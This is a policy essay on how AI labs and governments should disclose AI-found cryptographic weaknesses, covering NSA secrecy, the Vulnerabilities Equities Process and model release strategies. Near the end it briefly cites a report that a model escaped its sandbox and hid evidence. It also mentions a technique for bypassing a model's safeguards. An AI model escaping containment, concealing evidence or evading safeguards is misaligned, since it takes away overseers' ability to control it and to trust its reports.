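Most organisations can't replace all their old cryptography at once, so a warning that doesn't say which algorithm is weak leaves them without information they need to decide what to replace first. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems to migrate, can manage 20 a year, and uses the weak algorithm in 20 of the 100. If the hospital knows which algorithm is weak, it can replace those 20 systems in the first year. If it doesn't know and picks an order at random, the last of the 20 will on average be the 96th system it replaces, after about 4.8 years.

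Naming the algorithm also helps attackers, because they then know where to look. The next table uses the earlier formula for rediscovery, 1 − e^(−rt), and starts from a rate of 0.1 hostile discoveries a year.

| What the warning names | Hostile discoveries per year | Years until the last affected system is replaced | Chance that attackers find the method first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.1 | 4.8 | 38% |
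| The algorithm, and the rate doubles | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |
| The algorithm, and the rate rises tenfold | 1 | 1 | 63% |

Naming the algorithm shortens the wait by a factor of 4.8, so it is the safer choice for this hospital if it raises the rate of discovery by less than that. Nobody knows how much it would raise the rate. The increase is probably larger now that people can set AI agents to work on a named target, and smaller if experts have already guessed which algorithm it is. The benefit also depends on how quickly a defender can migrate. A company that can migrate everything within a year gains almost nothing from knowing the name, while one whose equipment will take ten years to replace may be exposed whether or not the algorithm is named.

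Estonia named the affected identity cards in 2017 without explaining the flaw, and Project Zero now names products before a fix exists. Both could expect a repair within months. The December agencies asked for a migration that will take years, which makes a hint more dangerous, so it was reasonable not to name the algorithms at first. An agency that withholds the names can still tell organisations which uses to protect first, such as long-lived secrets, or brief the operators of critical systems privately.

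The December texts should have been clearer about urgency. "No immediate threat" could describe an attack three years away or one 15 years away, and an organisation that needs five years to replace its digital signatures can do so in an orderly way only if the attack is 15 years away. The agencies could have given a year by which organisations should assume that an attack is possible, without explaining how they had chosen it. Existing deadlines also need restating, because a hospital administrator is unlikely to know which date applies when specialist reporters differ. Otto reported that the June executive order had moved the federal completion date from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still had until 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems.

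The practical advice was better. The NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise the systems that manage their keys and certificates, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move web services to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic. These steps are worthwhile whichever algorithm is weak. In a statement that Otto quotes, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations to find out their cloud providers' plans, and recommended "a measured approach" for most users and systems. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

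That advice helps smaller organisations least. Segal expects small firms to benefit when their cloud providers migrate, but thinks those with critical data on their own networks will struggle. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which stands to gain from faster migrations, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff would find it hardest. Although a warning can't provide them with money, it can include advice on what not to do. Horne's advice to take a measured approach partly did this. The US agencies could have said just as plainly that nobody should switch off a working system or skip testing to meet a new date.

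People also need some reason to believe a claim they can't check. The agencies published no proof, and NCSC vouched for the discovery without saying whether its own experts had examined it. For most readers, the agreement of two governments and eight large companies was probably enough. It was less persuasive to those who distrust the NSA. A statement from named outside cryptographers who had seen the work, like the one CIRG made about the lattice papers, would have helped.

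The easiest omission to fix is the lack of a date for further disclosure. The agencies and the companies could promise an update every three months, even if it says only that their assessment has not changed. Setting a date for publishing the methods would be unwise, because nobody can yet say when enough systems will have migrated. Regular updates would give readers less reason to treat each post by a well-connected executive as news. Readers would also infer less from silence between updates, provided that the agencies reserved the right to issue an urgent warning at any time.

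## Government control over what is published

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their unpublished findings before they told the public. The NSA, which then issued the most detailed advice, protects the government's secrets and so needs sound cryptography. But it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking codes. A laboratory that reports a weakness to the NSA therefore informs both the staff who have to repair it and the staff who might use it to read foreign communications.

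### One agency with two jobs

The NSA has acted on both interests. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that it could have kept for its own use. The flaw was in how Windows checked certain certificates, and an attacker could have used it to pass off malicious software as genuine.

The NSA behaved differently over Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that become cryptographic keys. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over this standard, which NIST then withdrew. Whoever chose the standard's constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the "random" numbers. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised changes in its firewalls, and outside researchers showed that somebody had replaced one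 of these constants, which made the suspected NSA back door useful to someone other than the agency.

Splitting the agency would reduce the conflict. In December 2013, a review panel appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate organisation. The NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence directorates in 2016. A reasonable argument for keeping them together is that people who break codes are good judges of which codes will fail. In Britain, too, the defensive body, the NCSC, is part of the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ.

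### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. It dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish a charter for it until November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to concern about the government's hoarding of exploits, which had grown after the government lost control of classified hacking tools.

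An agency that discovers a flaw submits it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat notifies the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the decision, and then they try to agree. If they can't, the Equities Review Board votes, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council.

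The board has members from ten bodies: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through Defense, and NIST is part of Commerce. Companies, independent researchers and foreign governments have no seat, even though their systems may have the flaw.

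| Interest | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, how likely are adversaries to find the flaw, and would users install a fix? |
| Intelligence, policing and military operations | How valuable is the flaw, and could agencies get the same information another way? |
| Commerce | What would happen to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known? |
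| Foreign relations | What would happen to relations with other countries? |

The board can also choose an option between disclosure and silence, such as publishing advice on reducing the risk without describing the flaw, or limiting how agencies use the flaw. If the board decides not to disclose a flaw, it must reconsider that decision every year.

Rob Joyce, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his view that they can be used against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." Joyce called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government. His argument is serious because a government that disclosed every flaw would lose some of its ability to detect people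 who threaten its citizens.

Outsiders can't judge how well the board strikes the balance. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of these were reconsidered from earlier years, so the annual review sometimes changes the outcome. But the appendix omits how many flaws the government kept secret, and it lists the number that vendors have since patched as unknown. When Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* came out, ODNI had released only the fiscal 2023 appendix, although the law required one for every year since 2018.

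In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The agency did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them, and the figure excludes any that never reached review.

The charter exempts some flaws from the normal process because of sensitive operations or agreements with foreign partners, under rules in a classified annex. The agency concerned reports these flaws directly to the board's chair. Agencies also don't have to submit poor configurations, the misuse of a product's ordinary features, or products designed without any security. The procedure is currently a policy that a president can change. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes putting it into law, with coordinated disclosure as the default.

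### Does it cover weaknesses in mathematics?

Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. CyberSecPolitics' *Holes in Math* (2016), a blog post by a writer who had worked with the NSA, had earlier called the process a sham because it dealt with individual bugs and left out both mathematics and whole classes of bugs. An agency that discovers a new type of programming mistake may be able to exploit hundreds of programs, yet it could submit one of those bugs and keep the general idea to itself. A mathematical advance is even more general than a new type of programming mistake.

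The charter's wording is less clear than these critics suggest. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and a better method of solving a mathematical problem is not obviously such a weakness. But agencies that find a flaw in any cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the process. The NSA has approved some of the most widely used algorithms, so a practical attack on one of them would seem to fall under this rule.

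The process might not cover an earlier or more theoretical result. It concerns exploitable flaws that the vendor doesn't know about, whereas an asymptotic result may be impossible to exploit and a public algorithm may have no vendor. The charter also counts a flaw as newly discovered only if the government found it after February 16, 2010. Agencies may submit older discoveries, but the definition doesn't require it. If NSA mathematicians had found a weakness in the 1990s, the charter would not clearly require the agency to bring it to the board.

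Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. There is no public evidence that it did. If it did, he argues, the rushed migration now beginning was avoidable, and people outside the intelligence agencies should have had a say in whether to keep the secret. Secrecy would also have delayed anyone ready to migrate as soon as they heard the news. The board's usual questions are poorly suited to weighing this delay, because they are based on the assumption that a vendor can fix the flaw soon after disclosure.

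### Heartbleed and EternalBlue

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. About half a million secure websites were vulnerable. According to Soghoian, Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources in reporting that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, saying it had learned of Heartbleed when the public did.

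No document made public since then has settled the dispute, but the dates fit Bloomberg's account only if the NSA found the flaw quickly. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code on March 14, 2012, and Bloomberg's article appeared on April 11, 2014. To have known for two years, the NSA would have had to find the flaw within four weeks of the release, or within just over three months of the code first appearing in OpenSSL's public files. An agency that studies every change to important encryption software could do that. But if the denial is true, the largest codebreaking agency in the United States missed a serious flaw in such software for two years, which is a reason not to assume that it already knows whatever an AI laboratory finds.

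EternalBlue is much better evidence of the harm secrecy can do. It was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Unnamed former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. By then, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained it.

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft released a patch, after the NSA had reportedly warned the company |
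| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue |
| May 12 | The WannaCry worm, which the US and British governments attribute to North Korea, began to spread |
| June 27 | NotPetya, which they attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine |

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The White House estimated that NotPetya did $10 billion in damage worldwide, although that worm also spread in other ways.

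Secrecy caused only part of this damage, since the patch was available 59 days before WannaCry. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and many of the machines would have been replaced in that time. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes how the leak led experts to demand more openness about the equities process.

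The NSA may also have exposed some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools during an NSA attack and rebuilt them. A government that uses a secret flaw therefore risks revealing it to the target, which a laboratory would not risk by keeping the flaw in a locked file.

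### Sixteen years of silence about DES

A mathematical secret can last longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed DES, which in 1977 became the US standard for encrypting data. Nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the cipher's internal tables, and some outsiders suspected a back door.

In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of related messages. It worked against many ciphers but did surprisingly badly against the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM's team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design reasons secret because explaining the tables would have revealed the method and reduced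 the US lead over other countries in cryptography.

In this case, keeping the method secret did not harm people who used DES, who gained a stronger cipher, but it did harm designers elsewhere. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 without knowing about the method, and Biham and Shamir showed that FEAL was far weaker than DES. FEAL's users would have been exposed to any government that knew the method.

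DES also shows the agency doing both of its jobs on the same product. The NSA helped make the tables strong, but according to its declassified history it also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits. By 1998 a civil liberties group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

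As academics began to study cryptography in the 1970s, the government tried to control their work directly. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if an agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. In April 1978 the office sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had built a voice scrambler. Breaking an order could mean two years in prison. After protests from the university and the press, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

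The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which recommended in February 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. If the agency objected, it would explain why as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for advice. The author would still be free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any such restraint.

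The scheme could work only while authors chose to take part and few copies of a paper circulated, and neither condition lasted. Cryptography acquired its own conferences and an international association in the early 1980s, and much of the best research came from other countries. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, described two new ciphers in a paper that the company sent to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and it could no longer be withdrawn.

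By the 1990s the government was relying more on export rules, which treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel J. Bernstein, who later helped reconstruct the ROCA attack, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case therefore did not settle whether the government can require permission to publish cryptography.

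### What the NSA is reportedly considering

Reuters reported on December 6, 2026, that the NSA was weighing new restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography research. Most of the report, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources.

| Reported claim | Support | What is undecided or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA may require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work | Two unnamed sources | Who would need one, and how the NSA would enforce the rule |
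| It may limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms | Two unnamed sources | Whether this would go beyond the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced |
| It may require a first look at significant findings | Two unnamed sources | What counts as significant, and how long the NSA could hold a finding |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the NSA's request | Two unnamed sources, with earlier press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic | How complete the pauses are and when they will end |
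| Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October | One unnamed source | Which projects stopped |

The sources said the NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends the proposals as formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography.

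Other accounts differ on how much pressure the government applied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the request a directive and questioned the NSA's legal authority to issue one. It also described a plan to cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. A court would distinguish a request from an order, even if a company that depends on government goodwill may see little difference.

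On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies. The passages quoted in the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) do not mention clearances, limits on users or a first look. The denial is hard to reconcile with a pause in cryptography research, unless the agency meant AI technology in general.

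If there was a pause, it did not prevent all publication. Anthropic released its lattice papers on November 30, more than a month into the reported pause. The company had shown drafts to the government two weeks earlier, although no rule required it to. Making such review compulsory would mainly add the power to delay publication.

### The case for control

On a podcast released the same day as the Reuters report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong.

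This argument has some force. Intelligence agencies know which systems their own governments depend on and something about what their adversaries can do, while a laboratory has to guess. An attack on widely used cryptography could harm billions of people who have no relationship with the company that found it, so it would be strange to leave the decision entirely to that company's managers. Altman's support is still weak evidence for government direction, because it relieves OpenAI of a difficult responsibility and large companies can get clearances more easily than small rivals.

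The risk of theft is another reason for control. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. Stopping the research leaves less to steal, but it also keeps defenders from learning which systems are weak.

A rough calculation with invented numbers can compare the risk of theft with the risk of not doing the research. Suppose that a hostile government would find a certain weakness on its own at a rate of 0.1 a year, and that migration takes five years. If an American laboratory finds the weakness first and defenders start migrating immediately, there is a 39% chance that the hostile government finds it before they finish. A 10% chance that it steals the laboratory's finding raises that to 45%. If nobody does the research, defenders have no warning and keep using the weak system, so the chance reaches 63% after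 ten years and continues to rise. The chance of theft would have to be about 39% for avoiding the research to be as safe as doing it over ten years.

The comparison assumes that defenders would not migrate without the finding. Many are already migrating because of quantum computers, so giving them another reason has less benefit. The comparison also assumes that someone tells defenders about the finding. If the NSA received it first and kept it for intelligence, defenders would face the risk of it being stolen and get nothing in return. A first-look rule would be much easier to justify if it set a deadline for warning the affected organisations and gave the decision to warn them to people who don't collect intelligence.

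### Who loses from the restrictions?

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would continue research that Americans could not do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Goldwasser makes a related argument about research in general. The historical record supports both in the long run, but the delay varies.

| Secret | Who held it | How long it lasted | How it ended |
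|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years, from 1974 to 1990 | Academics published it independently |
| Encryption equivalent to RSA | GCHQ | 4 years, from 1973 to 1977 | Researchers at MIT invented it independently |
| EternalBlue | NSA | More than 5 years | The Shadow Brokers published it |
| Google's quantum circuits | Google | 63 days after the announcement | A French researcher published similar ones |

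These cases can't show how long secrets last on average, because the table leaves out secrets that are still intact. The longest-lasting one dates from a time when few people outside governments studied cryptography. Still, a delay of even a few years would be valuable if organisations used it to migrate. A temporary restriction could therefore be useful even though Soghoian is right that the United States can't keep the mathematics to itself.

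The limit on commercial users, like the companies' own safeguards, would not apply to other laboratories' models. It would work best against people who lack the skill or equipment to run a downloaded model, but those people are also the least likely to turn a mathematical weakness into an attack. It could also prevent an academic from testing a new cipher, unless the company had a reliable way to approve legitimate researchers.

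Under the proposed clearances, companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or take them off the work, because the US normally gives clearances only to its citizens. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once it was classified.

In January 1987, the US Patent Office, at the US Army's request, ordered Adi Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute to keep an invention secret. They had applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity using a zero-knowledge proof. All three were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order after American researchers protested.

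Excluding foreigners would also weaken the defence. Two Belgians designed AES, Chinese researchers broke MD5 and weakened SHA-1, and many of the designers of the new post-quantum standards are European. CIRG also has members from outside the United States. A panel of Americans with security clearances could keep a secret more easily, but it would have fewer people who could find a mistake.

Researchers may already be losing time. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that leading American AI companies were at a virtual standstill while people were worried about old algorithms. The paused research can also produce evidence about the new algorithms. Until it resumes, nobody at those companies adds to the record of failed attacks that CIRG asked for, so organisations have less information when they choose replacements. Two months is a small loss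 in a five-year migration. An open-ended pause would be more serious, and the reports give no date or condition for ending this one.

### Do Chinese models trail by 90 days?

The source who described Anthropic's lost time said some estimates put Chinese models "only 90 days behind their American counterparts." By those estimates, a 60-day pause would use up two-thirds of the lead.

Most other estimates of the American lead are longer than 90 days. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A 60-day pause would use up about 28% of a seven-month lead. Both estimates are old enough that the gap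 may have changed.

These figures compare models across many tasks and don't measure skill at cryptanalysis specifically, so a laboratory with excellent cryptographers could do better in that field than its general ranking suggests. The figures also mostly cover public models, while Anthropic and OpenAI made their December findings with unreleased ones. If those unreleased models were three months ahead of the public versions, a Chinese laboratory 90 days behind the public frontier would be about six months behind them.

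The pause also doesn't stop American companies from improving their models in other ways. When they resume cryptography research, they will have better tools than when they stopped, so they may recover some of the lost time. A rival that continued during the pause would still have had two months to find something first.

The exact length of the lead matters less to defenders than how long their migration takes. An organisation that needs five years to replace its cryptography can't finish in three, seven or even 14 months. A large technology company might protect its most important systems in that time, if somebody had told it which ones to start with.

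## What suits an AI lab

A mathematician who finds an attack can keep it secret by telling nobody, but an AI lab also has to decide what to do with the model that found it. If the lab sells access to the model, a customer who asks the same question may get the same answer, even if the lab never publishes the attack.

### Releasing the model can release the finding

The attack on HAWK, the proposed signature system, needed little besides the model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found, developed and tested it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack extended well-known tools, which nobody had applied so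 thoroughly before. Anyone with a comparable model and enough money could apply them as thoroughly.

News that a laboratory has broken a system may also help others break it, because it gives them a reason to keep looking. When another Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve the best attacks on AES, Claude first concluded that there was nothing easy to find. It improved an attack on a weakened version of the cipher only after the researcher insisted that a new idea was worth looking for.

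An AI lab can measure this risk in a way that a lone researcher can't. It can test its released models on the same target, along with other companies' downloadable models run on its own machines, and count how often they find the weakness. If a few runs succeed, other people will probably find it soon. Even if 50 runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% a run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 100 outsiders made one attempt each, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

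Safeguards on a released model reduce the risk but don't remove it. As an invented example, suppose people would rediscover a weakness 0.06 times a year without the model, releasing the model adds 1 rediscovery a year, and safeguards prevent 90% of those added rediscoveries. The chance of rediscovery within five years, by the earlier formula, is 26% if the laboratory withholds the model, 55% if it releases the model with safeguards, and over 99% if it releases the model without them. Withholding the model helps only until a rival releases an equally capable one. That may take months, while a migration takes years.

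### What laboratories publish about tests and safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic ability before release, but the joint statement Anthropic published on December 5 gives no threshold for delaying a release. Such tests led to the unpublished findings behind the government's warning, so a laboratory that tests thoroughly should expect to make findings it has to keep secret.

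In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a public test with 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier systems, and between six and 12 of the full-strength systems in its second tier. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes its makers as aiming to track whether AI cryptanalysis is becoming a serious factor and to test proposed systems before anyone deploys them. Outsiders can use a shared test to compare models, though attackers can also use it to choose which model to try. The public can't learn anything from it about an unreleased model unless the laboratory reports the score.

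Anthropic restricts use by releasing the same model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it gave Mythos to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Fable passed requests on guarded topics to a less capable model. Releasing an ability in stages like this gives defenders an advantage for as long as the safeguards work.

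Those safeguards block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. At launch they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some over harmless requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Anthropic expects its filters to keep blocking some benign uses. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, and that a new filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

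Requests about cryptography may be especially hard to filter, because a designer testing a new cipher and an attacker studying a deployed one can ask for the same calculation. The filter then has to go by which system the request concerns or who is asking. The companies' promised safeguards on their internal models also matter. Only staff can use the most capable models, and without safeguards a dishonest employee could use one to repeat a discovery without opening the restricted files.

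### GPT-2 and the publication debate

Laboratories have argued about model releases since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and released its smallest version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two students at Brown University released their own full-sized version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but nobody could tell whether the delay had helped or had never been necessary.

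The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked researchers to describe possible harmful consequences in their papers, research leaders to consider them earlier in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately. These were good habits, but the recommendations didn't cover whom a laboratory should warn about a dangerous result or how long it should wait. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing models that was closer to current practice. It advised companies to restrict access to the most capable models at first.

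In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, gave it to a closed network of partners and briefed the US and British governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company put Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general sale 63 days later.

The case for caution was stronger than in 2019, when the worry was fake news. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. Companies also have more control now. OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back because it had released the model as files that anyone could copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts, but it loses that control if it lets people download the model or if somebody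 steals it.

### Many findings, few people to check them

A human cryptographer might publish a few attacks in a year. Anthropic's July announcement covered two main results and also mentioned unfinished attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers and small improvements against three more algorithms. The company admitted it was reaching the limits of its own knowledge. Mythos took about a week to find the AES result, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

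If a laboratory made one such finding every week and had one pair of researchers to check them, 39 of the 52 findings would still be unchecked at the end of the year. Computer-checked proofs, like those for November's lattice papers, shorten the work. An attack that runs from start to finish is quicker still to check, because researchers can choose a key and see whether the attack recovers it. The findings that a laboratory can confirm fastest are therefore often the most dangerous, and those left waiting are mainly uncertain claims about distant threats. A sensible laboratory would check claims about systems in use first, and would not alarm the public about a claim that nobody has checked.

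Omissions are also easier to notice when a laboratory publishes many results than when a researcher publishes twice a year. In October OpenAI published a list of 376 mathematical papers, and Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, repeated another writer's question about why none concerned cryptography. Six weeks later the company confirmed that it was withholding some findings. A laboratory that regularly announces results should say in advance, whether or not it has found anything, that it reviews some subjects separately.

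### Publicity, profit and a head start

An AI lab gets publicity for its models when they produce alarming results. In *Cryptopocalypse*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) accused Anthropic of running a scare campaign around the lattice papers and profiting from it. Recht wrote that there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results", which needed a quantum computer of impossible size. The accusation goes too far, because Anthropic said plainly in its announcement that the results had no practical consequences, and other people spread the rumour about RSA. But the company did gain attention from two weeks of secrecy, and it would be naive to ignore that when judging whether the secrecy was necessary.

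The company also sells Claude Security, a product for business customers that uses Mythos's capabilities, according to the September system card. A firm that finds flaws and sells a tool for dealing with them has a reason to make them sound urgent. It also has a reason to play down a finding that might delay a model's release or lead to new government restrictions, and outsiders can't assume that the two incentives cancel out.

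Advance knowledge is also valuable in financial markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared around the December warnings. It gives no evidence that anyone traded on private information. Still, a laboratory should forbid anyone who knows about a finding from trading in assets it might affect, and ask outside reviewers to accept the same rule.

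Laboratories can also protect themselves first. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the weaknesses before the public did, so they could plan their own migration earlier. Part of this head start is justified, because an attacker who used a weakness to break into the laboratory might steal the method or the model. This reason doesn't apply to the company's ordinary products, where early protection is only an advantage over competitors and their customers.

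Friendly governments also heard before the public did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the NSA briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. Hospitals in countries without close ties to the US use much of the same cryptography but had to wait for the public notices.

### Proposals for disclosure norms

Researchers, companies and critics proposed several norms in 2026, though none covers the whole problem. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish summaries of their tests for severe risks, a description of each new model's capabilities and safeguards, and a risk report at least every six months. Regular reports would let outsiders follow a laboratory's abilities without waiting for an alarming discovery, but they wouldn't settle what to do about a particular weakness. In July the company said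 researchers should consider how to respond if a model broke a system in real use, and asked academia, government and industry for help; within months it had to make that decision itself.

Google had already offered part of an answer in March, when Babbush and Neven gave evidence for their warning about cryptocurrencies and explained which parts of the technology were safe. The December notices at first gave little evidence and little explanation of what was safe. Google's method of proof suits only some attacks, but any laboratory can list the systems that its finding doesn't affect, unless the list would reveal which system is affected.

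Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST, whose job is civilian standards, as its main voice instead of the NSA. This would work only if the briefed experts could say more than "trust us", and each extra fact might help an attacker. CIRG, the panel that reviewed the lattice papers, asked laboratories to report their failed attacks too.

Shah (2026), in *I take the crypto warning seriously. I also want a deadline*, accepted that people should start preparing before they see a full proof. In return, Shah wanted the companies that signed the warning to commit to a date for finishing their own migration and to say when everyone else will have enough information to decide for themselves. Shah also pointed out that two companies' signatures are not two independent replications of the result.

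The coordinated statements of December 5 illustrate this problem. Caputo and colleagues describe how the White House promoted the labs' statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence. Agreeing on a message ended the previous days' contradictions but gave the public no new evidence.

Nobody has proposed a convincing way to handle hints from individuals. The timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a warning from Elon Musk early on December 3 and a post the next day in which he saw "no immediate risk". It also includes a hoax about another mathematical result, which an OpenAI executive had to deny. A lab could brief only people who agree to keep quiet, including about having been briefed, and appoint one person to answer questions.

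Outsiders also need a way to judge afterwards whether the laboratory acted promptly. A laboratory could give an independent body a sealed, dated record of each serious finding and of everyone it told, to be published once the danger has passed.

### The four options compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the earlier cases. They assume that the finding is correct.

| | Embargo | Staged release | Full publication | Warning without details |
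|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of remedy | Fast if a few vendors can fix the problem; otherwise most users can't start | Fast for those told first | Everyone can start at once, including attackers | Everyone can start, but some will doubt the claim |
| Chance of rediscovery | Lowest at first; rises when capable models come out | Rises with each stage | Attackers don't need to rediscover it | Higher than under embargo, because people know there is something to find |
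| Ability to check the claim | Only those briefed | A few experts first, everyone later | Anyone with the expertise | Nobody else, unless the finder supplies a proof or named reviewers |
| Risk of leaks | Grows with time and the number of people told | High, because the circle keeps widening | None left | Low for the method, high for hints |
| Fairness among users | Poor while it lasts | Uneven, but tolerable if the stages are short | Equal notice, unequal ability to respond | Equal public notice, but insiders know more |
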